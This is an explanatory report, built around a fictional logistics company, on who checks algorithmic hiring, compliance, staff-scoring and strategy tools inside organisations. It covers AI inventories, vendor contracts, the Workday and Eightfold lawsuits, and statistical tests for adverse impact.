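# Who monitors algorithmic decisions inside organisations: hiring, compliance, culture and strategy

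## What organisations hand to algorithms and who is meant to check them

An algorithmic decision is one that software makes, recommends or materially shapes, whether about people or about an organisation. Employers use such software to sort job applications, flag possible misconduct, score staff and draft advice for senior managers. Some of it is artificial intelligence (AI), which infers from its input how to produce an answer, and some applies fixed rules that a person wrote. Depending on the system and the country, the people responsible for checking the results may be the managers who use the software, compliance and risk specialists, internal auditors, the board, regulators or the courts. They have different information and powers, and a system can affect thousands of applicants or employees before anyone responsible for checking it has examined what it does.

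According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a running survey of US employees, 53% used AI in their work at least a few times a year as of August 2026, and 16% used it daily. Those figures count people who use AI tools themselves, not job applicants whose CVs are scored by a program. A December 2025 survey of 1,908 human resources (HR) professionals by SHRM, the American association for the profession, is more relevant. It found that 39% had AI in their HR function, with recruiting the most common use at 27%. It also found that 56% said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments, even by ordinary measures such as cost and productivity.

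### One company and its four systems

Calder Freight is a fictional logistics company with 5,000 employees. Its head office is in Manchester, and it has warehouses near Rotterdam and a sales office in New York, so British, EU and New York City rules all apply to it. It uses four systems.

| System | What it produces | Who built it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | A score and a rank for each job applicant | An outside supplier | Recruiters in HR |
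| Misconduct-alert system | Alerts on unusual expense claims, payments and messages | An outside supplier | The compliance team |
| Staff-scoring tool | A weekly score for each driver and warehouse worker | Calder's own data team | Depot managers |
| Strategy chatbot | Drafts of market analyses and board papers | An outside supplier | The strategy director's office |

Calder adopted these four systems separately. HR bought the ranker to handle a large number of applications, compliance inherited the alert system from an earlier contract, the data team built the scoring tool at the request of one depot, and the chatbot came with a subscription to office software.

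### Software that decides, recommends or shapes

When Calder advertises its graduate scheme, the ranker scores every CV and sends a rejection email overnight to anyone below 40 out of 100. No recruiter opens those applications, so the software makes the decision. The misconduct-alert system only makes recommendations. When it marks a driver's fuel claim as unusual, a compliance officer reads the claim and either opens a case or closes the alert.

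The chatbot does neither. The strategy director asks it for a paper on whether Calder should expand into Poland. It drafts three options, the director tidies the wording, and the board picks one. The software has shaped what the board saw, and the board might have chosen a fourth option, such as buying a local competitor, if the draft had included it. The staff-scoring tool has a similar influence. It doesn't propose warnings or bonuses, but a depot manager who writes annual reviews beside a list of staff, sorted from lowest score to highest, will probably start from the list.

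The EU's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions among the outputs of an AI system. How far an output settles a matter also depends on what people do with it, so the same tool can recommend in one case and decide in the next. *Key findings*, published in 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 early-career roles. Suppose Calder receives as many, switches off automatic rejections and asks its recruiters to read the 500 highest-ranked CVs. The ranking is then a recommendation for those 500 applicants but a decision for the other 9,500, whose CVs nobody reads. Calder bought the tool to avoid reading all 10,000, which at five minutes each would take one recruiter about 833 hours, or 21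 working weeks.

Employers can misjudge how much of a hiring decision they leave to algorithms. Most of those who spoke to the regulator said they used automated tools only to support decisions, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2026). But the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on talks with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, concludes that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions, which require extra safeguards under UK law. The employers had volunteered, and the regulator neither audited them nor studied what happened to applicants, so the finding doesn't show how common the practice is across the economy or how much harm it does, though firms that volunteer to talk to a regulator are unlikely to be the most careless.

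The legal category is also narrower than the everyday one. Many employers begin with yes/no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and filter out everyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO does not count the result as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule and evaluates nothing. The applicant is still rejected, so somebody needs to notice if Calder's form requires a driving licence for a job that involves no driving.

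Software that shapes what managers see is the easiest to miss. An analyst can count rejections and compare alerts with what the compliance officers did about them, but an option left out of a draft leaves nothing to count. The minutes accurately record that the board considered a paper from the strategy director and voted. Anyone who later reviews the vote will read the same paper, and will find the gap only by going back to the underlying material. Legal duties also cover this kind of influence unevenly. The AI Act's duty to notify people, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, covers high-risk systems that make or assist in making decisions about individuals. It may well cover a ranked list of drivers, but it does not cover a paper about the Polish market, even though people could lose their jobs if the expansion fails.

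### Vendors and deployers, monitoring and audits

The vendor is the company that builds or sells a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own decisions. The EU law term for the vendor is "provider". An organisation also counts as a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, according to the definitions that Germany's Bundesnetzagentur reproduces for companies. Calder is therefore only the deployer of its CV ranker, but it is both provider and deployer of its staff-scoring tool.

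The distinction matters because the vendor knows how it built and tested the ranker, while Calder knows which jobs it uses the ranker for, whom it rejected and how its hires turned out. A vendor that tested its product on applicants for office jobs may not know that a customer now uses it to pick drivers. Each can blame the other when something goes wrong, and rejected applicants have begun to sue vendors as well as employers.

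Monitoring is the repeated checking of a system's outputs while it is in use. For example, an HR analyst at Calder might compare the pass rates of men and women every month. An audit is an independent examination against stated criteria at a given time, and it ends in a report. New York City requires audits for some hiring tools, in which an outside firm examines last year's results against a formula in a statute. Neither replaces the other, because the analyst works for the department that bought the tool and so is not independent, and the audit does not cover updates the vendor installs afterwards.

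The AI Act requires both companies to monitor. The vendor must carry out post-market monitoring, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines as collecting and reviewing experience from the systems it has sold to spot any need for correction. The deployer of a high-risk system must monitor its own use. According to the text the European Commission publishes, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must also inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. After a postponement in July 2026, these duties will apply to recruitment and staff-management tools from December 2027.

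### The three lines model

Organisations usually divide up the checking using the three lines model, which separates the people who run an activity, the people who oversee its risks, and independent internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, issued the current version in 2020 as a revision of the older "three lines of defense" (IIA, 2020). It updated the paper in September 2024 to match the glossary of its new audit standards.

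Board members meet a few times a year and delegate the work to managers. The IIA's *The Three Lines Model* explains that this puts two degrees of separation between the owners and what happens inside the organisation. The board can ask managers what is happening, but they have an interest in the answer, so the board also needs confirmation from somebody independent of them.

People in first-line roles deliver the organisation's products and services and manage the risks of doing so. Some organisations place HR in the second line, but the IIA places it in the first, along with other support functions. The way Calder's recruiters use the ranker therefore needs an independent check from outside HR. Second-line specialists provide expertise, monitoring and challenge on matters such as legal compliance, information security and quality. They may report directly to the board, but the IIA holds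 that they are never fully independent of management, because their advice forms part of management's decisions.

Internal audit has the third-line role. It answers to the board, which hires and fires its head and approves its plan. It has free access to people, records and data. To stay independent, it makes no management decisions and gives no assurance on work it was recently responsible for. If Calder's internal auditors had helped to design the staff-scoring tool, a qualified outsider would have to audit it. All these roles operate at the same time, and one team may hold both first- and second-line roles.

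Two of Calder's systems do not fit this scheme well. The compliance team is supposed to challenge how others use software, but it is itself the user of the misconduct-alert system. This overlap is probably common. In SHRM's survey, 37% of HR professionals said that legal and compliance functions led AI governance in their organisations. The IIA describes second-line staff who also make the decisions as being "in the kitchen making sausages". The other system is the chatbot. A board supervises largely through the reports that managers send it, and the chatbot now drafts some of those reports.

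The board oversees all three lines and is ultimately accountable for how the organisation governs itself. Pearce and Kotopski (2021), in *Algorithms and the Enterprise Governance of AI*, list algorithms, data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage as the seven things that need oversight. They warn that many boards lack the knowledge to ask about them, and that in some organisations compliance may be the only one that gets attention. A board that looked only at compliance would learn whether Calder had broken a rule about staff scores, but not whether the scores are related to good work.

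Outside the organisation, audit firms and other assurance providers examine a system when the board asks or a law requires it. Regulators can demand explanations and impose penalties. Courts act when somebody sues, generally on one dispute at a time and long after the software produced the output.

### Accountability

Accountability here means that an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The forum asks questions and passes judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a veto or the loss of a post. Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, developed this definition for European government in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Someone other than the forum can impose the consequences. For example, an ombudsman exposes bad practice, and parliament puts pressure on the minister.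 Internal audit works in much the same way, since auditors report and the board or management acts.

Bovens argues that transparency alone does not amount to accountability, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it. Calder could post the ranker's pass rates on its website every quarter without having to answer to anyone for them.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the definition to AI. Kun sometimes describes the AI itself as the agent that must answer, but in the workable version a forum questions a responsible party about the AI. That version is more useful to an employer, since a fine or a dismissal cannot deter a CV ranker. Kun also adds a step after the sanction, in which the developers update the system, because accountability is meant to improve future conduct. At Calder, a driver whose score has dropped can ask the depot manager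 why. The manager owes the driver an explanation but does not have one. The data team could explain the drop, but nobody has told the team to do so.

### Duty, access, skill and power

A person who must answer for a decision afterwards may still be unable to catch an error in it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four things a person needs to reduce a system's risks: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Overseers have only a "pseudo-option", not real causal power, if the stop button does not work or their workplace ignores their interventions by default. Modest powers can still suffice. The paper suggests that for a tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report problems to the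 vendor. The UK regulator's standard for human involvement in hiring is similar. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the person must have the authority, discretion and competence to change the outcome before it takes effect.

Oversight of any algorithmic decision can be tested with four questions: who is accountable for checking it, who has access to the outputs and the records behind them, who has the skill to judge them, and who has the power to stop the system. The test leaves out self-control and good intentions because they belong to individual reviewers and cannot be read from an organisation chart.

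Calder's hiring policy gives the duty of checking the CV ranker to the head of recruitment, who sees only the shortlist. An HR analyst can open the records of rejected applicants and knows enough statistics to compare them, but no one has given the analyst that task. Only the procurement director, who has never seen the ranker's results, can suspend the contract. Although these three people together have everything needed to check the tool, Calder has an accountability gap: an output has consequences, but nobody has both the duty and the means to review it. Calder could close the gap by giving the analyst the task and the head of recruitment the authority to switch the ranker off. For the strategy chatbot, Calder would first have to create a duty to check what the chatbot leaves out, because no policy assigns one.

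## Listing the algorithms in use and settling who answers for each

Calder could give its CV ranker a proper reviewer because it knew the software was in use. An organisation that doesn't know which software makes or shapes its decisions cannot put anyone in charge of checking it. The usual remedy is an inventory with one entry for each system. It should cover programs that apply fixed rules, such as those that check yes/no answers on application forms, as well as AI.

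### Finding the systems

No single record identifies all four of Calder's systems. Purchasing records show the CV ranker and, if someone checks the contracts that renew automatically, the misconduct-alert system. They don't show the staff-scoring tool, which the data team built without buying anything, or the strategy chatbot, which is invoiced only as part of an office subscription.

Software logs fill some of the gaps. Sign-in records and network traffic show which services employees connect to, so they would reveal that the strategy director's office uses the chatbot every day, but not that the chatbot drafts board papers. Somebody has to interview the staff to learn that, and it helps to ask about the work instead of the technology. A depot manager who answers no to "Do you use AI?" may still mention a list of drivers ranked by score when explaining how annual reviews are done.

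Vendors also add features to products that a customer already has, which leaves no new purchase to record. Workday, an American maker of HR software, includes a feature called Candidate Skills Match in its recruiting service. It extracts skills from a job posting and an application and rates the match between them as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Customers can turn the feature on or off, and Workday can see whether they have enabled any AI features, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) in a lawsuit against the company. An HR administrator at Calder could turn on a feature like this from a settings menu and start scoring applicants without anyone in compliance knowing. Calder should therefore ask each vendor every few months which AI features are active on its account and since when.

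### What one entry records

Calder's first honest entry for the CV ranker might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Scores CVs from 0 to 100 for the graduate scheme and, since January, for driver vacancies |
| Effect of the output | Automatic rejection below 40; recruiters see the rest in rank order |
| People affected | About 10,000 graduate applicants and 1,500 driver applicants a year |
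| Owner | Head of recruitment, who sees only the shortlist |
| Vendor | Outside supplier; contract runs to June 2027 |
| Settings | An HR administrator chooses the cut-off score |
| Last test | By the vendor before launch, on applicants for office jobs; none by Calder |
| Who can switch it off | Procurement director, by suspending the contract |

The entry records the gap in accountability for the ranker and shows that nobody has tested the tool on drivers. Writing only "Owner: HR" on the form would have hidden that gap. The owner should be one person in a named post, and the form needs a separate line for who has the power to switch the system off, because that is often someone else.

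Calder should update the entry once it closes the gap. To stop the harm quickly, the head of recruitment needs only the power to turn off automatic rejection, which can be done without ending the contract. The entry also needs a new date whenever the vendor updates the model or the administrator moves the cut-off, because the last test may no longer apply.

### Tools that nobody approved

Employees also use AI tools their employer has not approved, which IT departments call "shadow AI". A recruiter at Calder with 200 CVs to read might paste them into a free chatbot and ask for the best 20. That is an algorithmic decision about 200 people, made with a tool Calder has not bought or tested. The recruiter may also have sent the applicants' personal data to a company that has no contract with Calder. If the recruiter uses a personal phone, the chatbot's use will not appear in Calder's purchasing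 records or network logs.

Gallup found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year. At that rate, about 2,650 of Calder's 5,000 employees would use it, though the number may well be lower because so many of them are drivers and warehouse workers. Gallup's figure does not show how many users had permission, or how many used AI to make decisions about people rather than for tasks such as tidying an email.

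Interviews are the most likely way to find such use, but staff have reason to keep quiet if they expect punishment. Calder would probably learn more by announcing a period in which people can report their tools without penalty, and then offering an approved alternative for the tasks they describe. If Calder only bans the tools, the recruiter will still have 200 CVs to read and will have a reason to hide how they were read.

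### Incomplete lists in New York

New York State's first inventory of its own AI shows how a list can fail even when policy requires one. Agencies began reporting their systems to the state's Office of Information Technology Services in March 2025, and the office published the inventory that December. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that it listed 19 programs from only 13 of roughly 100 agencies. The programs ranged from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people.

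Zou compared the list with contract records and public announcements and found several omissions. The Department of Motor Vehicles had listed two tools but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The State Police and the state's homeland security department both use Dataminr, a service that monitors threats, but only the latter had listed it. At least seven county social services departments had chatbots that were not on the list. One of the counties, Onondaga, said it had told state officials about its chatbot but had not taken part in the inventory.

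Some of the gaps may come from the policy's wording. Agencies had to report AI that "directly impacts the public", and the published list left out purely internal tools. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that agencies could reasonably disagree about software that ranks grant applications or flags cases for investigation. Agencies could also ask to withhold a tool for privacy or safety reasons, so some gaps may be deliberate. The state has not said how many agencies asked.

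Nobody independently validated the entries. The technology office's director told a budget hearing that he would guess the list "is smaller than it should be". In April 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits the state government, had already criticised the guidance to agencies as inadequate and predicted that the inventory would miss some uses. The nineteen entries are therefore what agencies chose to report, and are a poor measure of how much AI the state uses.

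New York City has had longer to work on the problem. In 2023 the same Comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance at a sample of city agencies. A follow-up report found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks, but it still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesman pointed out that the city's March 2026 annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That is an improvement, but without an independent search nobody can tell how many tools are still missing from the list.

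A system can also be on the list without anyone outside the department checking it. New York's Labor Department listed Eightfold, a hiring platform it uses to match job seekers with vacancies. Eightfold faces a lawsuit over its screening practices. When a state senator asked how the technology office was managing the risk, the office's director said it could help but the risk was the department's to take. The office later dropped a rule that would have required the department to assess its risks jointly with the office. The department, which is the first line in the three lines model, now largely assesses itself.

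Calder can avoid the worst of this problem with little effort. Someone outside the departments that fill in the forms can pick 20 software contracts and 20 services that appear in the network logs, then check how many of those that affect decisions are in the inventory. If five are missing, the inventory needs more work before the board relies on it.

### The problem of many hands

An inventory lists each system's owner inside the organisation, but several other companies may have built parts of the system. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computer systems, which many people and companies build together.

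Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that each part of a hiring system can look unbiased separately while the combination still discriminates. One company may supply the parser, which turns a CV into data fields, and another the ranking model, while the employer chooses the cut-off.

Suppose Calder's ranking model gives 20 points for a degree and 5 for each year of experience, and the parser fails to read part-time jobs. A graduate with six years of full-time work scores 50. Another graduate, with three years full-time and three part-time, should also score 50 but gets 35, below Calder's cut-off of 40. If more women than men have worked part-time, the system will reject more women. Yet the parser makes the same error for both sexes, the ranking model adds up its inputs correctly, and Calder applies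 the same cut-off to everyone.

Sharma and Molamohammadi divide the difficulty into four "convolutions". Evaluation convolution means that testing each part separately misses a bias that arises only when the parts work together. Attribution convolution means that once someone notices that the system rejects more women, no company can identify the cause, because each sees only its own part. Remediation convolution means that the party with the legal duty to fix the fault lacks the technical control to do so. Calder answers for its hiring but cannot rewrite the parser, and the parser's vendor cannot change Calder's cut-off. Accountability convolution is the overall result, in which no party can see and control enough of the system to make sure that the whole is fair.

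Changes over time make all four worse. A vendor may retrain its model without keeping the old version, and an employer may change a cut-off without recording the date. A tool with acceptable results on 1,000 applications a month may produce unequal ones on 10,000 during a hiring surge, when different people apply. The vendors may also have tested their parts of the system against different definitions of fairness, such as equal selection rates and equal error rates, which one system generally cannot satisfy at once.

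The study reviews research literature and three sets of regulations. It did not test a working chain of products, so it explains how suppliers can obscure a bias but not how often they do. It also claims that even with full cooperation no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too strong, since the study recommends audits that test the parts both separately and together, which cooperating companies could arrange.

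An employer can also learn a good deal without its vendors' help. Calder knows who applied and whom the system rejected, so if it has data on applicants' sex, it can compare the rejection rates of men and women without seeing the code. To find out why the rates differ, it needs help from its vendors, which it is more likely to get if the contract requires it.

### What to put in the contract

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend most of the terms below. Calder should add a right to see every applicant's score, including those of rejected applicants, because its analyst cannot compare groups using only a shortlist.

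| Subject | What the vendor agrees to |
|---|---|
| Data | Give the deployer every score, with the software version and settings behind it; disclose whether it shares applicants' data or uses the data to train models for other customers |
| Test results | Disclose how it tested for bias, which definition of fairness it used, what it found and where the tool is known to fail; cooperate with outside auditors |
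| Changes | Give notice before it updates or retrains the model; keep a dated history of versions |
| Faults | Correct bias in its own training data or model by a deadline; agree in advance who pays and who coordinates when the fault lies between several suppliers |
| End of contract | Hand over the records and explain what happens to applicants' data |

Notice of changes is useful only if it arrives early enough to act on. With 30 days' notice, Calder could run last year's applications through the new version, compare the results with the old ones and postpone the update if the new ones look wrong. If the email came on the day of the update, the analyst could find a problem only after the updated system had rejected people.

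Two rulings by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in the lawsuit against Workday, both dated 29 May 2026, show why a customer should not assume that it can get test results later. She refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She also held that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data. Workday lacked the necessary control over that data because, under its standard contract, the customer owns it, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026).

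The rulings concern what opponents can demand in a lawsuit, so a vendor can still promise its customers more. But a vendor that tests through its lawyers may refuse to share the results, because it could lose the privilege by doing so. Calder should therefore ask the vendor to run a separate test for its customers. The ruling on applicant data also gives employers a reason to make sure they can find that data. If they own it, plaintiffs and regulators have good reason to ask them for it.

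Calder may not get all these terms. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that customers depend heavily on large technology providers, which depend very little on any one customer. If the vendor refuses, Calder can look for another supplier or rely less on the tool, for instance by ending automatic rejection. A contract settles only which of the two companies pays. It does not bind the applicants, who can sue either company if the law allows.

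### Mobley v. Workday

The main question in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court for the Northern District of California, is how far the law allows applicants to sue a vendor. Derek Mobley, who sued Workday rather than the employers, is an African American man over 40 who has a finance degree and lives with anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites and been rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m.

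The main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Workday replied that US discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and that it is neither. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin agreed in part, finding that Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday was an employment agency. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

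However, the statutes define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, and Lin allowed the case to continue on that basis. She started from the principle that an employer cannot escape liability by handing a traditional function, such as hiring, to another company. Rejecting applicants is part of hiring, and Mobley had alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, doing more than applying the employer's own criteria.

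Lin contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview the older ones. The company that made the spreadsheet software is not liable as the employer's agent. At this stage she had to take Mobley's allegations as true, so she decided only that Workday could be an agent.

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim. The standard was low, and certification only meant that the court would notify other applicants over 40, who could then opt in. Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, that each customer chooses which features to use, and that the applicants had different qualifications. Lin answered that a "low" score from Candidate Skills Match could count as denying a recommendation, and that the collective included only people whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Differences in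 qualifications did not matter at this stage, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, not losing a particular job.

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, and that notices could go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that an allegation of widespread discrimination is not a reason to avoid notifying the people affected.

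The case then widened to include new plaintiffs and claims under California law. In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination act does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. She dismissed the California claims of plaintiffs who lived elsewhere but let them try again, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the ruling on age claims early, according to Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

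Lin ruled on the revised California claims on 22 June 2026, in an order that Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris summarise in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs had by then alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, and Lin ruled that this was enough of a connection with the state. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent answers directly for its own part in regulated activities. If the plaintiffs prove their case, a vendor could be liable under California law even if no employer is.

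Lin also removed a new race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants. She removed both because the plaintiffs lacked permission to add them, so she did not rule on whether they were sound.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news report based on the two filings, Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features and that the employers made every decision. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs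 had obtained did not include it.

Workday argues partly from the fact that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The features may have made little difference, but these reports cannot rule out a difference in rates between older and younger people, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply anyway. A proper test would compare how often each age group advanced with the features on and off.

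These are one side's arguments. Lin has not ruled on them, and at this stage she will examine the evidence more strictly than she did in 2025. A hearing on both motions is due on 9 March 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) notes that if Workday wins on the collective, the applicants would have to pursue their age claims individually. Few people could afford to do that over one lost job application. The dispute over who was scored also gives employers a reason to record when they turn each feature on and off.

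### Kistler v. Eightfold

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, two job applicants are trying another way to hold a vendor responsible for its scores. They filed the case in a California state court in January 2026, and it is now in the same federal district as *Mobley*. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they allege that Eightfold compiles information about applicants, scores them and labels them with phrases such as "team player" or "introvert" before any person reads the application.

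The plaintiffs say this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs credit reports and background checks. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* that the Act's definition of a consumer report covers such an agency's communications about a person's character as well as their creditworthiness. An employer that wants a consumer report must first tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission, according to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*. It must also take further steps before rejecting someone because of the report.

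This theory avoids the hardest part of Mobley's case, which is showing that the software disadvantages older applicants. That takes data he has struggled to get. The Kistler plaintiffs need to show only that the scores are consumer reports and that Eightfold did not follow the required procedures. The National Law Review puts the damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so one such violation for each of 10,000 applicants would come to between $1 million and $10 million.

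Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided. If that is true, it can argue that it only helps employers read their own applications and does not gather information on people to report to others. But the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and uses it to evaluate other people for other jobs, which a tool that only read one employer's applications would not need to do.

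Critics object to extending an old law to a new product. *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, a June 2026 opinion article from TechTarget, argues that legislators should settle the matter. The case for applying the Act is that it was meant to let people see and correct the information others use to judge them, a purpose that fits an unseen score at least as well as a credit file. But seeing a score would not by itself show whether the tool treats groups equally, so employers would still have to test for bias even if the plaintiffs won.

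### What the courts have not decided

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Lin has not decided whether Workday in fact acted as its customers' agent, or which scores count as a refusal to recommend someone. The employers are not defendants, so the case will not decide whether any of them broke the law. When TechTarget's article appeared in June 2026, the court in *Kistler* had not yet decided whether an applicant's score is a consumer report.

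Neither case has settled who is liable when the vendor and the employer each contribute to a rejection. Under Lin's reasoning, a vendor is not liable as an agent if the employer alone chose the criteria, but it may be if the software makes its own recommendations. Calder's ranker does not fit neatly into either category, because the vendor's model produces the score of 35 and Calder's cut-off of 40 turns it into a rejection. Even a clear answer from California would not bind courts hearing claims from applicants in Manchester, Rotterdam or New York.

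## Testing a hiring tool for unequal outcomes

Calder can use its own records to test whether its CV ranker rejects more women than men, without waiting for the courts.

### Choosing the decision point and collecting outcomes

The analyst first picks a point at which applicants drop out. At Calder, this can happen at the ranker's cut-off of 40, when recruiters choose whom to interview, or when the manager makes offers. A test that compared only applicants with hires could miss a biased ranker if managers favoured the women who got past it. A test of only the cut-off could miss bias if women passed it as often as men but clustered at the bottom of the ranking, which recruiters don't read. Calder should test the cut-off, the 500 highest-ranked CVs and the interview list separately, bearing in mind that recruiters may simply follow a biased ranking.

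The analyst needs the outcome, vacancy and date of every application, along with the score and settings that the vendor supplies. Applicants give their sex, age and ethnicity on a voluntary form that recruiters cannot see.

Suppose that in January and February 400 men and 300 women apply, and 120 of the men and 69 of the women reach the pass mark of 40. The selection rate is the number who pass divided by the number who applied, so it is 120/400 = 0.30 for men and 69/300 = 0.23 for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which for women is 0.23/0.30 = 0.77. If women had passed at the men's rate, 90 would have passed instead of 69.

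### The four-fifths rule and the legal test

The usual test for an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Calder's ratio of 0.77 is just below that threshold. It would have been exactly 0.80 if three more women had got through.

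A court would not decide the case on that number. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The legal test began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026), and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. Once a plaintiff has proved that one of an employer's selection methods has a disparate impact, the employer has to show that the method is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The statute sets no threshold, so an employer can lose with a ratio of 0.85 or win with 0.70.

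The rule can also miss large differences in rejection rates when most people pass. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a basic screen, the impact ratio is 0.92, which easily satisfies the rule, but women are rejected five times as often. An analyst who also compares rejection rates will see this difference.

The guidelines behind the rule may soon be withdrawn. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions to the US government, concluded in June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department says they pressured employers into racial discrimination, because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their intent. The EEOC then planned to withdraw the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

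Withdrawal would leave the statute in place. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, while employers would lose the official method for defending a test. It advises employers to keep their records. The worry about pressure is fair if an employer responds to a low ratio by adjusting scores by race or sex. But Calder could respond to its ratio of 0.77 by fixing the parser that fails to read part-time jobs, which would help every applicant who has worked part-time.

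### Could the gap be chance?

Even a tool that treats men and women alike will produce somewhat different pass rates in any two months. A significance test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The analyst pools everyone to get an overall pass rate, 189/700 = 0.27, and divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would normally vary:

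z = (0.30 − 0.23) / √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/400 + 1/300)) ≈ 2.06

By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Calder's z of 2.06 is only just significant, since the probability is about 4%.

The two tests measure different things and can give conflicting results. If 12 of 40 men and 7 of 30 women had passed, the impact ratio would be about the same at 0.78, but z would be only 0.62, and the analyst could conclude very little. With 5,000 applicants of each sex and pass rates of 30% for men and 28% for women, the ratio would be 0.93 and z about 2.2. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for that gap, and about 100 fewer women would reach the next round than if they had passed at the men's rate. Reports should give the counts, the ratio and the significance together.

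### Applicants whose sex is unknown

Now suppose that another 100 people applied in the same two months without stating their sex. Gerchick and colleagues, who found such gaps in most of the New York audits they examined, show how to put bounds on the result. Let *s* be the number of women known to have passed, *n* the number known to have applied, and *x* the number of applicants whose sex is unknown. If all the unknown applicants were women, the women's selection rate would lie between these limits:

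*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ women's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

For Calder, the women's pass rate is at least 69/400 = 0.1725, if all 100 failed, and at most 169/400 = 0.4225, if all 100 passed. Dividing these limits by the men's rate, held at 0.30, gives an impact ratio between about 0.58 and 1.41. The data are compatible with anything from a serious disadvantage for women to a large advantage.

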